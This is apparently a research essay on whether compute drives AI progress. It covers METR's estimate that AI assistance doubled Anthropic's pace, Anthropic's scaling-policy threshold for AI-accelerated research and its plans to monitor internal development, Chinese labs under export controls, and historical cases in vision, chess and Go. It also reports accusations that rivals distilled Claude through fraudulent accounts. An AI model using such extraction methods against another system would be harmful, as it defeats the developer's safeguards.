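| METR's overall judgement for well-specified tasks | about 2x, plausibly 1.3x to 3x |

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives the Haiku figure and explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) gives the alternative estimates. The drop to 1.4x is hard to interpret, and Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports two explanations that METR considers. AECI may have understated how good Anthropic's earlier models were, which would exaggerate the later rise, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

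The earlier trend may also be a poor baseline. According to Infobae, METR acknowledges that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. The baseline for METR's overall judgement starts in March 2024, before any developer had released a reasoning model. Epoch AI tested four measures of AI progress and found an acceleration in three. The best fit was one straight line for reasoning models and another for the rest, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast. A baseline that includes progress from before and after reasoning models arrived is lower than the pace Anthropic had already reached by mid-2025, so part of the measured doubling may come from that earlier change. That would not explain why the trend steepens around October 2025, a year after the first reasoning model, unless Anthropic was slow to benefit from the new methods.

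The evidence that the faster pace has lasted comes from the three internal models, which continue the steeper line but can't be tested by anyone outside Anthropic and METR. Thezvi grants that the released models alone are consistent with a single jump at Claude Mythos, followed by progress at the old rate. One unusually large training run could produce a jump like that without any lasting change of pace.

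All these estimates concern tasks that a program or a language model can grade. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR warns progress on messier work may not have accelerated as much. AI agents are also likely to speed up the kind of research that produces gains on automatically graded tasks, because they can run an experiment, read the score and try again without waiting for a person to judge the result. Some acceleration seems likely given the range of estimates, but the evidence for a doubling is much weaker.

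### What METR ruled out

METR says it is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Training compute may still have contributed to progress. If Anthropic kept increasing it at the old rate, that growth would have kept raising scores by about the same amount each year, and the extra progress must have come from something else.

Some rough figures show how much else would have had to change. Suppose that training compute grows 5x a year and better methods are worth another 6x, the main estimates for frontier models given earlier. Effective compute then grows 30x a year. Index scores rise roughly in line with the logarithm of effective compute, so doubling their pace requires growth of 30², or 900x, a year. If training compute still grows 5x, better methods must supply the remaining 180x. On a logarithmic scale, that is

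ln(180) / ln(6) ≈ 2.9

times the old rate of algorithmic progress. Anthropic's actual rates are secret and could differ a good deal from these. Still, if training compute kept to its old trend, algorithmic progress must have sped up by more than the index did.

METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI, and thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. As Rodriguez summarises METR's reasoning in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, a burst of hiring, a new source of data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but none of them explains why it lasted. AI assistance fits better because it grew throughout the period.

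The argument about breakthroughs is open to doubt. A single discovery usually raises scores once without changing how fast they rise afterward, but reasoning models also made scores rise faster, and the faster trend continued for more than a year. A similar discovery inside Anthropic in 2025 could have done the same. METR may have seen evidence against this, since it had records of algorithmic efficiency and of which staff had contributed to which advances. Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure, so readers cannot tell whether METR saw such evidence.

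### Tadepalli's objection

The economist Karthik Tadepalli objects that Anthropic's research compute probably grew as well. METR's confident statement covers training compute, which can grow at a different rate from research compute. Final training runs are a small part of what a developer spends on research, as Denain and Wu showed for OpenAI. METR also distinguishes training compute from experiment compute when it discusses possible bottlenecks. A company could keep its training runs on the old trend while giving its researchers far more chips for experiments, and its methods would then improve faster.

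Tadepalli estimates the effect with a simple version of the production function:

pace of progress = labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Suppose research compute and the pace of progress both doubled. The extra compute would multiply the pace by 2^0.45, or 1.37, leaving a factor of 1.46 for labour. Effective labour, meaning people plus the help they get from AI, must then also have doubled. On a logarithmic scale, compute accounts for 45% of the speed-up and labour for 55%.

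The result depends heavily on how much research compute grew, which Anthropic has not published. The table shows what the same formula gives for other amounts of growth, assuming in each case that the pace doubled.

| Growth in research compute | Effect on pace | Compute's share of the speed-up | Growth in effective labour needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1x | 0% | 3.5x |
| 1.5x | 1.20x | 26% | 2.5x |
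| 2x | 1.37x | 45% | 2.0x |
| 3x | 1.64x | 71% | 1.4x |
| 4x | 1.87x | 90% | 1.1x |

METR's 80% would fit this formula if research compute grew by no more than about a third. That would be slow compared with OpenAI, which planned to triple its compute budget for 2026, although that budget also pays for serving customers. Todd writes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year by the spring of 2026, which meant more money for compute. But Anthropic's shortage of capacity in the second quarter would have been a reason to move chips from experiments to serving customers.

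Tadepalli's formula gets some indirect support from METR (2026). In a July note, METR guessed that Anthropic's overall research would go twice as fast once its researchers were about 3.5 times as productive (the first row of the table). Since 3.5^0.55 is almost exactly 2, this guess implies about the same weight on labour, 0.55, that Tadepalli uses. Neither METR's guess nor Tadepalli's weight comes from measuring how Anthropic's research responds to compute.

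Under the formula, growth in research compute can explain the acceleration only if that growth sped up, the same condition METR set for training compute. Research compute was already growing before October 2025, while the best ECI scores rose at a steady rate. If new ideas keep getting harder to find, developers need that growth just to maintain the old pace.

Both calculations can be right because they measure different things. Tadepalli calculates how much slower progress would have been if Anthropic had kept the previous year's research compute. He considers a doubling of that compute, without which the pace would have been 27% lower. METR asks why progress departed from its earlier trend. Tadepalli's comparison is more useful for judging whether compute holds AI back, because a developer that lost access to new chips would lose the ordinary growth in compute as well.

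Progress in algorithms may also have sped up more than progress in scores. If methods improved 2.9 times as fast, as in the earlier example, a doubling of research compute would explain 29% of the change instead of 45%, and effective labour would then have had to grow about fourfold. In either case, research compute could have contributed substantially even if the growth of training compute didn't change.

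### Is AI labour also compute?

Labour and compute are harder to separate than Tadepalli's formula suggests, because AI agents run on chips. The 30,000 agents at work in August did research that would otherwise have required people, so they count as labour in both the formula and METR's 80%. Yet an outside researcher with the same model but little money could not have run 30,000 of them.

Anthropic's speed-up therefore depended on at least three kinds of compute: training compute to make a model good enough to help, inference compute to run many copies of it, and research compute to test ideas from people and agents. METR has ruled out faster growth only in training compute. The public evidence does not show whether the money Anthropic spent on agents would have achieved as much if spent on experiments.

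### How much faster did the researchers work?

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic staff who used the company's most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. They had reported about half that figure a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, according to the Indian Express. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. People put little effort into their answers, and speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same factor.

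Tadepalli's formula can be used to check the polls. If effective labour had grown 12-fold, progress would have been 3.9 times faster (12^0.55), even with no extra research compute. That is above the whole range METR considers plausible. Either most staff gained much less than the poll suggests, or labour contributes less to progress than it does in the formula.

Anthropic's earlier claims had a similar problem. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* examined Anthropic's report of a fourfold gain from Mythos. The most natural interpretation is that AI helps as much as if every technical employee worked four times faster at everything, including meetings and thinking. Redwood considered a speed-up that large very unlikely. In the formula, it would have more than doubled the pace of progress, yet Anthropic wrote in the Mythos system card that the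 overall gain was "well short of" 2x.

A company can also produce much more code without learning much more. In a July note, METR considers what an eightfold increase in code per researcher would be worth, and lists reasons the extra code might contribute little to research. Staff may write some of it because programming with AI is fun. Researchers also still have to choose the questions and interpret the results, and faster programming doesn't shorten that work.

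METR's interviews give a more modest picture than the polls. Staff said AI had accelerated research mainly by assisting people and was not yet making the most important contributions on its own. That is compatible with Claude "leading" 26% of the work if the parts it leads are easier or less important than the rest. But METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

### Has Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

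The cause of the acceleration has practical consequences for Anthropic because its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules for managing the risks of its models, includes a threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates research. Rodriguez describes the threshold as the point at which Anthropic's AI speeds up research enough to fit two years of progress into one. By then, the company plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development.

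In its August risk report, Anthropic held that its models had not reached that point. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low but thought they might plausibly have crossed the early-warning threshold already. METR added that the public version of the report "overall understates the level of acceleration", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In May, METR (2026) had also found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a small and poorly framed staff survey.

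After reading her colleagues' assessment, Ajeya Cotra of METR went further and wrote, in a comment thezvi reproduces, that Anthropic appears to have already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold. METR's central estimates leave some doubt if Rodriguez's description is exact, because AI itself must then account for the doubling. If AI's share is 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale, it contributes a factor of 1.74, which falls short. On Tadepalli's figures, with research compute doubling, labour contributes only 1.46. At the upper end of METR's range, an overall speed-up of 3x, an 80% share would be 2.4x, well above the threshold. Cotra's reading is reasonable for an early-warning rule, which should take effect before anyone is certain.

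Benjamin Todd, also quoted by thezvi, extrapolated Anthropic's figures for the share of work that Claude leads. On that trend, Claude would be leading the company's research by mid-2027 and might have automated nearly all of it by the end of that year. This assumes that the remaining work will be about as easy to hand over as the first quarter, which is doubtful because developers normally automate the easiest tasks first. But recent forecasts of the speed-up have been too low. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had expected only 1.15x to 1.3x this year, and METR's team had not expected a substantial speed-up.

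### What the episode can say about bottlenecks

METR saw no evidence that algorithmic progress, training compute, experiment compute or data would prevent further progress at Anthropic over the next 12 months. It has little confidence in this finding, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as the company supplied more information. Anthropic was also still adding compute, so the finding doesn't show whether progress could continue without more chips.

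A doubling of the pace is also too small to settle the dispute between Davidson and Epoch AI about ceilings. With research compute fixed and equal initial weights on the two inputs, doubling the pace takes 4 times as much labour if r is 0, and about 5.2 times as much if r is −0.4. Estimates of effective labour at Anthropic vary too widely to distinguish between these values of r. If research compute had stayed constant, the speed-up would count against the strictest view, in which extra labour achieves nothing without more compute for experiments, but research compute probably did not stay constant.

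McCandlish says that many of METR's conclusions match his own, but that it is hard to tell exactly how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. He has promised a report with the company's own analysis, including where Anthropic stands in relation to its scaling policy. The most useful addition would be how fast Anthropic's research compute grew before and after October 2025, with the chips that ran AI agents counted separately from those that ran experiments.

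## Comparing developers with more and less compute

Anthropic's speed-up is hard to interpret because several inputs grew at once. Comparing companies is another way to test whether compute determines progress. If it does, the developers with the most compute should have the best models, and those who lose access to chips should fall behind.

Besides compute, companies differ in the skill of their researchers, their data, their management and what they are trying to build. A good model can itself bring a company more compute, because it attracts customers and investors whose money buys chips. According to Second Thoughts, OpenAI and Anthropic have both benefited from this kind of loop. A ranking of companies is also a poor guide to the pace of the whole field, because if every developer lost half its chips, the order might stay the same while progress slowed for everyone.

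US export controls make the comparison with China more useful than most. The US government restricted Chinese developers' access to chips for national security reasons, not because their models were poor, so it is less likely that weak models caused the lack of compute.

### Chinese developers under export controls

The US first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in 2022, and a year later it tried to stop Chinese companies from ordering them through overseas affiliates. Many Chinese companies then rented computing power abroad, especially in South-East Asia, according to The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*. Since 19 November 2026, overseas data centres have needed a US licence to rent large amounts of advanced compute to Chinese companies.

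ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts the country's supply at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, including chips that Chinese companies use remotely. OpenAI alone had about 1.7 million at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be roughly a third of the country's compute. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that smuggled chips make up a fifth of the supply and remote access nearly a quarter, according to Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*. These figures are rough because people try to hide the trade, but they suggest that a large part of China's compute came through gaps in export controls. No developer was cut off completely, so the comparison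 is between developers with more compute and developers with less.

In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI (Z.ai) combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Chinese chips cannot yet make up the difference. David Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, cites an estimate that Huawei will produce only 1–2% as much advanced AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026.

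Chinese executives describe the shortage as serious. Martin Lau, the president of Tencent, told analysts that the new restrictions would slow the training of its Hunyuan models and delay updates. Eddie Wu, who runs Alibaba, said its shortage of computing power could worsen over the next two years. Tang Jie, the head of Z.ai, said early in 2026 that the gap between American and Chinese AI might be widening. But in June, after Elon Musk predicted that a Chinese company would match Anthropic's best model in early 2027, Tang replied that it "won't take that long". Executives have reasons to blame chips for delays and to sound confident about their models, so the delays are better evidence than what executives say.

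### What DeepSeek's training cost left out

The best-known argument that chips matter little is based on DeepSeek. In January 2025 the company released R1, a reasoning model that came close to OpenAI's o1 on some benchmarks and unsettled the stock market. Much of the surprise was about how little DeepSeek appeared to have spent. Its technical report on V3, the model it built R1 from, put the training cost at about $5.6 million, based on 2.8 million hours of chip time at an assumed price of $2 an hour.

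The figure is plausible. Epoch AI puts V3's training compute at 3.3×10^24 FLOP. That would take about 920,000 chip-hours at 10^15 FLOP/s per chip, so the chips would have run at about a third of that speed.

DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure covers only V3's final training run. It leaves out earlier research and experiments, as DeepSeek stated, as well as salaries and the reinforcement learning that turned V3 into R1. If final runs took the same share of research and training compute at DeepSeek as at Z.ai and MiniMax, about 12% to 23%, the compute behind V3 cost about $25 million to $45 million. That is still less than 1% of the $5 billion OpenAI spent on research and training compute in 2024, although OpenAI's figure covers many models. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about a tenth as many FLOP as o1, but calls the figure for o1 speculative.

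### How far behind they are

Most of the leading Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone can download their parameters. Epoch AI measured how far the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones between January and May 2026. For each day, it found the most recent date on which the frontier model was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. The average lag was four months, but it would have been six if Epoch had required the open-weight model to score strictly higher than the closed one. The average gap in scores was 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

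Other tests give somewhat longer lags. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two Chinese models on its own short cybersecurity tasks and on simulated networks where a model has to carry out a long attack by itself. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), AISI reported that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched a closed model released four months earlier when tested on the short tasks, and one released almost seven months earlier when tested on the networks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists later results on cybersecurity and on interpreting photographs of furniture assembly. yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) gives one of the shorter estimates, using the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index.

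| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| yaroslavvb, June 2026 | GLM-5.2 and closed models, general index | 3.4 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, ECI | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, cybersecurity | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 and closed models, cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, furniture assembly | about 7 months |
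| Epoch AI, since 2023 | Chinese and American models, ECI | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 |

The shorter estimates probably understate the gap. Epoch notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them more heavily to public ones. *How far behind are open models?* estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Part of that difference may come from how the models are run, because people who test open-weight models privately often rely on outside companies to run them, and some of those companies do it badly.

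It is also unclear whether the lag is shrinking. AISI measured a lag of six to ten months in 2025 and a shorter one since, but warned that open-weight models might not repeat the large jumps that two American models had made in April 2026. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, later tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 and found it far behind the leading American models at exploiting software flaws.

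A lag of several months is roughly what a large shortage of compute should produce. Within the Llama families, ten times more training compute added about 8 to 15 ECI points. A developer with the leaders' methods and a tenth of their training compute should therefore be 8 to 15 points behind, or seven to thirteen months at the recent pace of 14 points a year. The measured gap of 8 points is at the bottom of this range. The calculation is crude, because the Llama figures are noisy and the leaders rarely publish their compute. Still, the short lag is consistent with compute being important, and it suggests that Chinese developers get about as much out of each FLOP as American ones, or somewhat more, once everything they have borrowed is included.

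### Inventing methods and borrowing them

One explanation for this efficiency is that scarce compute forces developers to invent better algorithms. DeepSeek has devised influential methods, including an attention design that saves memory and a cheaper form of reinforcement learning. Epoch AI suggests that developers with little compute may take more risks on unusual methods, because a failed run costs a frontier developer much more. Prices are also consistent with this explanation. On AISI's short tasks, DeepSeek's V4-Pro performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, released five months earlier. On the tasks that both models solved every time, V4-Pro cost $0.28 a task, compared with $12.50 for Claude Opus 4.5. These are advertised prices, which depend on profit margins as well as efficiency.

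Developers with plenty of compute also invent methods. According to Epoch AI, modern transformer models, scaling laws and reasoning models came from Google and OpenAI. Those companies can test more ideas and pay more for talent. A junior researcher earns around $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Epoch also reports that every model at the frontier of the Epoch Capabilities Index since 2023 has been American. If better algorithms could make up for a shortage of chips, a Chinese developer should have taken the lead at least briefly.

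Copying other developers' methods explains this pattern better. Epoch gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. A small academic team came fairly close to its performance within seven months, before DeepMind had published the details. DeepSeek released R1 about four months after OpenAI announced o1. A training run may take about three months, so four months is close to the shortest lag that copying allows. Copying does not remove the need for compute, however, since MiniMax and Z.ai still spend far more on experiments than on final training runs. American companies can also copy what Chinese developers publish.

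Distillation favors followers more strongly, because they benefit from compute that someone else paid for. Epoch guesses from patchy evidence that distillation can make training several times more efficient across a broad range of abilities, but that it probably can't make up for a tenfold gap in compute. On a logarithmic scale, a sixfold gain would close 78% of that gap and a threefold gain 48%. The distilled model also has to be fairly large to perform well. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller models, one with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1% on GPQA Diamond, compared with R1's 71.5%, but one with 1.5 billion scored only 33.8%.

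American companies say that Chinese developers have distilled their models without permission. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude. It acknowledged that developers also commonly and legitimately distill their own models. Anthropic later made a similar accusation against Alibaba, involving 28.8 million exchanges, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China’s Alibaba illicitly distilled its models*. In September, Anthropic named Z.ai, Moonshot and several others. OpenAI has linked people associated with Moonshot to an attempt to extract its models' hidden reasoning.

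VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that Moonshot denies that distillation produced the gains in Kimi K3 and credits changes to the model's architecture. Brookings' *Why Washington fears China’s open source AI* similarly argues that distillation alone can't explain how close K3 is to the best American models.

The allegations involve enough data to matter. Epoch estimates that MiniMax's share, at least 10 million exchanges, could have supplied about 100 billion tokens, while DeepSeek needed only about 4 billion to distil R1 into smaller models. But nobody outside these companies knows how much of the data was used in training or how much it helped.

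A recent delay at Z.ai is some evidence that distillation did help. The company missed its planned November 2026 release of its next flagship, GLM-5.5. A person familiar with the matter said that better safeguards against distillation were part of the reason, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Those safeguards would have made little difference if Z.ai had relied only on its own algorithms. However, this explanation comes from one anonymous source, and there was a counterexample the same month, when Z.ai released the 750-billion-parameter GLM-5.4 and said a new design let it match models three or four times as large.

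The coming year should provide a better test, because American companies are blocking distillation while the US government restricts rented chips. Kyle Chan of Brookings told VOA that the two measures affect different stages of development. Less distillation should soon weaken post-training, and therefore the smaller updates between major releases. Less compute should mainly hurt the big pretraining runs behind new flagships. A person familiar with Moonshot said that losing all overseas compute could stretch the time between its major releases from six months to more than a year. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that the Chinese lag could grow to nine months. If flagships are late while smaller updates keep coming, compute is the more likely cause. If both slow down, it will be hard to tell which measure is responsible.

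### Companies with plenty of chips

By contrast, some developers have had far more compute than would be expected from their models' standing. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates for several models, though the compute figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 are speculative.

| Model | Developer | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 2.1×10^25 | 126 |
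| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | 5×10^26 | 147 |
| Qwen3-235B | Alibaba | July 2025 | 4.8×10^24 | 146 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | 6.6×10^25 | 150 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek | December 2025 | 4.2×10^24 | 146 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot | January 2026 | 5.8×10^24 | 148 |

Grok 4 and Qwen3-235B came out in the same month with almost the same score, although xAI used about 100 times as much training compute. If scores had risen with compute as they did within the Llama families, Grok 4 would have scored 16 to 30 points higher than Qwen. Public benchmarks may overstate Qwen's ability, and Epoch's estimate of Grok 4's compute could be several times too high, but neither seems likely to explain the whole discrepancy, so xAI's methods were probably much less efficient.

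xAI built two enormous data centres, Colossus 1 and Colossus 2, in record time. By the second quarter of 2026 it could not make use of the first and was handing it over to Anthropic, which was short of capacity, according to Second Thoughts. The same chips were evidently worth more to a company with better models and more customers. At xAI, where important staff kept leaving, something other than compute was holding progress back.

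Second Thoughts also counts Meta among the companies that have spent billions without reaching the frontier, and blames dysfunction and changes of leadership. But Meta scores close to the frontier on benchmarks. Its Muse Spark, released in April 2026, has an ECI of 155, compared with 158 for GPT-5.4 Pro, released the month before. That gap is well within the uncertainty of the scores.

Google is an even weaker example of a company that wasted its compute. It has almost as much AI chip capacity as Microsoft and Amazon combined, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 157 in February 2026, slightly above the models that OpenAI and Anthropic had released two weeks earlier. Google's weakness was in programming tools. Fewer than 1% of respondents to an informal survey preferred Gemini for coding, and some Google engineers reportedly threatened to leave if they had to give up Claude. Google's model developers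 can also use only part of its total capacity, because its many products need chips too and many researchers are queuing for them.

### What compute is necessary for

xAI's experience is strong evidence that compute is not sufficient for leading the field. Whether it is necessary depends on the goal. No fixed amount seems necessary for a given level of ability, since DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 20 points higher than GPT-4 with a fifth of the training compute. Followers benefit from rapid catch-up progress in algorithms, and from leaders who have already paid to find out what works.

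By Second Thoughts' count, only five companies have been able to spend the billions of dollars that a cutting-edge model now costs, and no developer outside that group has led the ECI since 2023. This does not prove that a small developer could never take the lead, because the companies with the most compute also have the most money and much of the best talent. DeepSeek came close to o1 with perhaps a tenth of the compute, but it did so after OpenAI had shown that reasoning models worked, so its success does not show that it could have got there first. Nobody has yet produced a comparable advance with so little compute without a leader to follow.

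## Old methods that began to work when hardware improved

Comparisons between today's developers cover only a few years, but the longer history of AI offers another test. If compute was the main thing missing, old methods should have started to work as computers got faster, without many new ideas.

### From Moravec to Sutton

Hans Moravec (1976), then a graduate student at Stanford, estimated in *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence* that the computers in AI laboratories were about a million times less powerful than the human brain, and he blamed this shortage for the field's disappointing progress. He thought brute-force solutions to most AI problems were already known but needed too much computation to run. He argued that researchers therefore spent their time looking for solutions that needed less, "even where there is no evidence that they exist".

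Moravec compared this to early aviation. With a powerful enough engine, almost any shape will fly, and engineers can refine the wings once they have some bad aeroplanes to study. He still expected researchers to need new ideas, but thought most would come from experiments that only faster machines could run.

He also expected the shortage to end soon. In 1976 a million dollars would buy about a thousand small computers, each somewhat weaker than his laboratory's PDP-10. He predicted that computing would become 100 times cheaper in five years and another 10 times cheaper in the five after that, so that by 1986 the same money would buy the equivalent of a million of these computers. This was much too optimistic. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, wrote that computer power had doubled every two years in the 1970s and every 18 months in the 1980s. At those rates, the gain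 by 1986 was about 64-fold, not 1,000-fold. He added that advanced AI systems had been stuck for decades at about a million instructions per second.

An unsigned reply from the same month is in a file marked with the initials of John McCarthy, who ran Moravec's laboratory. *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976) calls the claim about known brute-force solutions "simply false". It argues that existing ideas might not be enough even with a billion times more processing power, and that good enough programs might need no more than existing computers. It grants that the shortest path to AI might include Moravec's millionfold increase.

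The reply also argues that if Moravec knew a brute-force method for vision, he could have shown that it worked by running it slowly. By his own figures, a PDP-10 would need about 160,000 seconds, or just under two days, to process a single million-pixel picture as thoroughly as the human visual system does. A newer model would need about nine hours. Moravec had already used more computer time than that.

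The best-known modern statement of the case for compute came 43 years later. Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, a short essay by the reinforcement-learning researcher Rich Sutton, makes four historical claims:

1. AI researchers have often tried to build human knowledge into their systems.
2. This always helps in the short term.
3. In the long run it stops helping, and even holds back further progress.
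4. Breakthroughs eventually come from the opposite approach, which uses more computation for search and learning.

Search means trying many possibilities, such as sequences of moves in a game. Sutton's examples include speech recognition. Starting with a competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat programs built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract.

Moravec said that a shortage of compute was holding the field back, and estimated how large the shortage was. Sutton instead assumes that compute will keep growing and says which methods will benefit. His lesson would still hold if those methods took decades of hard thought to find, and he writes that in speech recognition people had to find a way to put the computation to good use. *The Bitter Lesson* therefore supports the idea that AI needs only more chips less strongly than people often suppose.

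### Image recognition

AlexNet is the most famous case of an old method that began to work. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton built it at the University of Toronto and entered it in the 2012 ImageNet competition, in which programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories. AlexNet's five best guesses missed the correct category for 15.3% of the photographs, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up.

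Most of the design was more than twenty years old:

| Part of AlexNet | What it does | When researchers introduced it |
|---|---|---|
| Convolution | Looks for the same small pattern everywhere in the image | Around 1980 |
| Backpropagation | Works out how to adjust each parameter to reduce the error | Widely used from 1986 |
| Rectified linear units | Pass on positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero | Known since the 1960s, common only from about 2010 |
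| Dropout | Switches off random units during training, so the network cannot simply memorise the images | 2012 |

The 1989 digit-reading network that Karpathy rebuilt already combined convolution and backpropagation. It had about 10,000 parameters and learned from about 7,300 small images, while AlexNet had 60 million parameters and learned from 1.2 million photographs.

Graphics chips made it practical to train a network of that size. Krizhevsky trained AlexNet in five to six days on two chips made for video games, splitting the network between them because neither had enough memory for all of it. The scale of training also answers the 1976 reply. A slow computer could have processed one picture in about two days (160,000 seconds), but AlexNet's ability came from learning from more than a million pictures, and going through them once at that speed would have taken about 6,000 years.

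AlexNet needed a large labelled dataset and some newer ideas as well as faster chips. With 60 million parameters, it would have memorised a dataset of only a few thousand images. ImageNet existed because people had put millions of photographs on the internet and Fei-Fei Li's team had paid online workers to label them. In one of the Toronto team's tests, a small network with rectified linear units, one of the newer ideas, learned six times faster than one with an older alternative. Without dropout, another newer idea, AlexNet overfitted badly.

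Nobody has measured how much each of these contributed to AlexNet's success. OpenAI's study of algorithmic efficiency starts with AlexNet, so the 44-fold saving in compute it found since 2012 excludes AlexNet's own advance. That advance may have been the most important step, since OpenAI noted that the first success at a task may depend on ideas that reduce the compute required from an impossible amount to a large one.

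The history only partly fits Moravec's argument. Vision improved dramatically once researchers had enough compute, and the Toronto team wrote that faster chips and bigger datasets would be enough to improve their results further. But Moravec based his estimate on hand-programmed operations, such as picking out edges, whereas AlexNet learned its own, using a method that was mostly unknown in 1976.

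### Chess

In chess, the basic method was old. In 1950, Claude Shannon described how a computer could play, and Alan Turing soon wrote an algorithm that looked two moves ahead. Like most later programs, it searched through possible moves and replies and estimated how good the resulting positions were. Turing had to do this by hand, which took 15 to 30 minutes a move. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, used the same basic method to evaluate 200 million positions a second.

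The number of positions to examine grows quickly as a program looks further ahead. If each player has 10 possible moves, looking four moves ahead means examining 10,000 positions, and looking six ahead means a million. Good programs skip most of these, but one early estimate was that each extra move of depth needed a computer six times faster. Each extra move added about 200 points to a program's Elo rating, at least for programs of moderate strength. Elo ratings measure playing strength, and a player rated 200 points higher should score about 76% against the weaker one. Multiplying the compute by a given factor therefore adds roughly the same number of points each time.

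*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) uses the ratings and computing power of chess programs from 1957 to 2019. A tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a gain of 242 Elo points, and differences in computing power explained 88% of the variation in ratings.

This does not show that hardware caused 88% of the progress, because programs improved over the same years. Ratings rose by 37.6 points a year while computing power grew by 38% a year, or 0.14 on a base-10 logarithmic scale. Dividing the first by the second gives 269 points per tenfold increase in computing power, close to the regression's 242. The regression would give a similar number even if better programming had supplied much of the gain. Thompson and colleagues acknowledge that their figure implicitly includes the changes in algorithms needed to use the extra power.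 They also measured computing power in positions examined per second, which a programmer can raise on the same hardware.

They give two other reasons to believe that more computing power caused the gain. Engineers in these fields run experiments in which they change only the computing power, and organisations would not have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on bigger computers that did not help. These reasons show that compute helped, but not that it caused 88% of the gain.

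Running one program at different speeds is a better way to measure hardware's share of the progress. In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, Grace (2013) found that doubling the processor's speed adds between almost nothing and 60 points. At 60 points per doubling, a tenfold increase adds about 200, which is also what Deep Blue's designers assumed. Computing power growing by 0.14 factors of ten a year would then add 28 points a year, or about three quarters of the 37.6 points gained each year. At 30 points per doubling, it would add only 14 points, or 37%. Grace concludes that hardware supplied about half of the progress in chess, which is between these two shares, but she warns that the data are very noisy.

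### Go

Go was much harder for computers than chess. After each player has made one move, a chess game can be in 400 different positions and a Go game in about 130,000. Go positions are also hard to evaluate, so methods that worked in chess did poorly in Go for decades, even as computers became thousands of times faster.

Go programs improved through a new search method, Monte Carlo tree search, which programmers introduced in 2006. It judges a move by playing out many games from it, partly at random, and concentrates on the moves that do best. Within a few years, programs using it were running on supercomputers. AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, combined this search with neural networks that had learned from human games and from self-play. Thompson and colleagues estimate that AlphaGo used at least 7,500 times as much computing power as Deep Blue.

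In their data, computing power explains 49% of the variation in Go ratings. Ten times more computing power was associated with 246 more rating points, almost the same as in chess, but programs with similar computing power differed far more in strength than in chess. The program itself also matters a lot. In Grace's report, MoGo, one of the best programs of 2008, played about as well with 64 simulated games per move as the weaker program FatMan did with 1,024.

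Sutton rightly counts Go as another success for search and learning at scale. But the search method that worked at scale was new in 2006, so Go supports Moravec less than it supports Sutton.

### New programs on old computers

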